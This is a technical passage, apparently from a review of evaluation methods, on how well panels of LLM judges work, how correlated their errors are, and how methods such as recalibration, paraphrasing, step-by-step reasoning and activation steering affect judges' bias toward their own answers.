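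A common summary of shared error is the effective number of votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which gives the three judges about 1.4 effective votes. Their average accuracy was 92% on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. Judges from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

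Part of that correlation may come from wrong labels, because every judge that answers a mislabeled pair correctly is counted as wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. For judges that are wrong on only 8% of pairs, a few bad labels could account for much of the overlap in their errors.

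Two other studies compared panels with their best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families three sets of questions about inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The study treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether an answer is correct, and tried every three-judge jury from its five best judges.

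| Test | Judges | Best single judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | 3 | about 93% | 93.3% |
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, SNLI | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| *SLMJury*, best jury | 3 | 89.55% | 89.61% |

No panel in the table clearly beat its best member, and on SNLI the panel was 6.5 points worse. On MNLI, all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The best jury in *SLMJury* gained 0.06 points but needed three times as many calls.

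Comparing a panel with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires labels. A panel protects a team without labels from picking the worst judge. Kohli makes a similar point about a 2024 paper that reported juries of smaller models beating one large judge, noting that the paper compared the jury with the average judge. But the protection a panel offers can fail. On a set of safety preferences, the three judges in Hossain and colleagues' test averaged 71%, while their majority vote reached only 68%.

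Up to a point, adding judges that make different mistakes helps more than adding good judges that make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, which raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 90.0% to 91.5%. Using only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 gave a higher accuracy of 93.3%, but the mixed panel was the best of those tested on the safety preferences, at 71.3%. Adding a different kind of judge may not add much independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of a typed decision model.

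When all the judges lean the same way, changing the voting rule can reduce error more than adding judges. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. They approved more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. The researchers used these verdicts to estimate the quality of each model that had written feedback. A majority vote reduced the worst error in those estimates only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most judges approved most of the bad feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. That threshold suits judges that approve too easily but would make results worse with judges that are too strict, so a team needs some labeled examples to choose it.

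### Recalibrating against the consensus

A team can also use a panel to correct a single judge. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten judges each produce Elo ratings of the same ten models. Elo, the rating system used in chess, raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's after each comparison, by more if the result was a surprise. The researchers then trained a small neural network to adjust each comparison so that every judge's ratings moved toward the ten judges' average. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same question, which lets it discount votes that may reflect self-preference.

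Before the adjustment, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812 on 100 open-ended questions that the network had not seen in training. The human ratings are preferences for ten models from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment provides no evidence about ground truth.

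The plain average of the ten judges correlated with human ratings at 0.89, better than the adjusted judges did, so averaging is the better choice for a team that can run all ten. The network is useful when a team wants to run one judge and correct it with little compute, although it still needs that judge's own answer to every question.

Choosing between the study's methods only by how well the judges agreed with each other would have led to a less accurate one. When the researchers removed the inputs that compare each answer with the judge's own, the judges' ratings agreed with each other slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, worse than with no correction.

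Moving judges' ratings toward a consensus can reduce their total error only if some judges overrate a model and others underrate it. Suppose three judges misrate a model by −60, +20 and +100 points. Their average error is +20, so moving all three ratings to the average reduces the total error from 180 points to 60. If the judges instead overrate the model by 20, 60 and 100 points, the average error is 60 and the total stays at 180. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that this will be common.

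Human labels are a better target. AICET's researchers used five sets of human-checked feedback to estimate how often each judge wrongly approves or rejects, then corrected the judges' totals, as in the win-rate calculation above. This reduced the worst error to 1.2% but required about 200 hours of annotation.

### Disguising who wrote the answer

If a judge favors its own answers because it recognizes them, disguising them should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. They used multiple-choice questions, so they knew which answers were right, and kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They graded each pair in both orders and dropped any pair whose verdict changed. The table shows four of their nine judges.

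| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | Success at recognizing its own answers | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% | −0.26 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% | +2.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% | +2.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% | +0.05 |

All four judges got better at rejecting their own wrong answers but still accepted many of them, and overall accuracy barely changed for two of the four. Across all nine judges, overall accuracy improved for six, with changes ranging from −2.80 for DeepSeek-V3 to +5.35 for Llama-3.1-8B.

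DeepSeek-V3 could lose accuracy because its own answer was the right one in 66% of its pairs. By the formula at the start of this section, the synonyms had to reduce its rate of voting for its own wrong answers about twice as much as its rate of voting for its own right ones to keep accuracy unchanged. Mahbub and Feng had identified DeepSeek-V3 as the judge that most favored its own wrong answers, so the synonyms lowered accuracy for the judge that seemed to need them most.

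The synonyms also probably didn't work by hiding authorship. Mistral Small gained the most in the table when its own answer was wrong, but it had almost never picked out its own answers in the first place. Roytburg and colleagues reran this experiment with their substitute test, which replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's, and found that Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 7.6 points less support than the substitutes. By this measure it had no favoritism to remove, yet it had the largest gain in overall accuracy from the synonyms. Perhaps awkward word choices made its answers a little less convincing.

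In a further step, each judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then recognized their own answers more often and favored their own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the style is the same, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. Disguising an answer cannot remove that preference without changing what the answer claims.

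The main risk of paraphrasing is that it changes the claim. Replacing "constant" with "steady" is harmless in a story but can make a correct mathematical statement vague. A stronger model that rewrites an answer may also fix its mistakes, in which case the judge is grading the rewriter's work. In Mahbub and Feng's test, paraphrasing the explanation couldn't make a right answer wrong because the chosen option stayed visible and unchanged, but free-form answers have no such fixed option.

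Mahbub and Feng checked in two ways whether altering answers had damaged them. Thirty annotators compared 500 original and altered answers and saw no difference in quality, and judges with no answer of their own in the pair changed their verdicts much less than judges grading their own. Code allows a stricter check, so they ran the original and restyled programs on the same test cases and discarded the 2% whose outputs differed. Restyling raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B on its own wrong programs against five of six rivals, though several of those comparisons rest on very few programs. Paraphrased prose can't be run on test cases, so a team that uses it should at least grade a labeled sample with and without the paraphrase.

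### Reasoning first, and changing activations

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lengthens its output but requires no change to the answers. Chen and colleagues reported that this reduced self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with the substitute test, the benefit was limited and inconsistent. Self-preference fell for some judges but tended to rise for the Qwen judges and on MMLU, the set of knowledge questions. Soumik's results on LLMBar suggest that written reasoning can still improve accuracy.

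The most direct intervention changes the judge's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to self-preference, then added a scaled version of it while the judge was running. They used two methods to find the direction. The first subtracts the average activations on biased verdicts from the average on unbiased ones. The second searches for a direction that makes the desired verdict more likely, and it needs far fewer examples.

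The study tested one small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, on news summaries written by itself and GPT-3.5. The labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, with 283 checked by hand, so accuracy against them measures agreement with those models rather than ground truth. For comparison, the judge was fine-tuned on examples of correct and incorrect verdicts.

The first three columns of figures show how often each method reversed a verdict. The last column shows a calculation for a hypothetical judge that starts at 80% accuracy. Out of 100 pairs, this judge wrongly picks its own summary in 20, correctly picks its own in 40, and correctly picks the other in 40.

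| Method | Wrong votes for itself reversed | Right votes for itself reversed | Right votes for the other reversed | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 82% |
| Searched direction | 97% | 47% | 50% | 61% |
| Subtracted direction | 97% | 87% | 23% | 55% |
| Always voting for the other summary | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The headline result, that activation changes corrected 97% of the biased verdicts, is accurate but misleading. The subtracted direction also reversed 87% of the judge's correct votes for its own summary, so it mostly pushed the judge toward the other summary, regardless of which was better. In this example, always voting against the judge's own summary would do better. The searched direction reversed about half of the correct verdicts of either kind, as random voting would.

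Fine-tuning corrected only half of the biased verdicts, but it is the only method in the table that raises the invented judge's accuracy. Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a prompt reminding the judge about self-preference, but it corrected none of the biased verdicts. Changing activations requires access to a model's weights, so outside teams can't apply it to judges available only as a hosted service.
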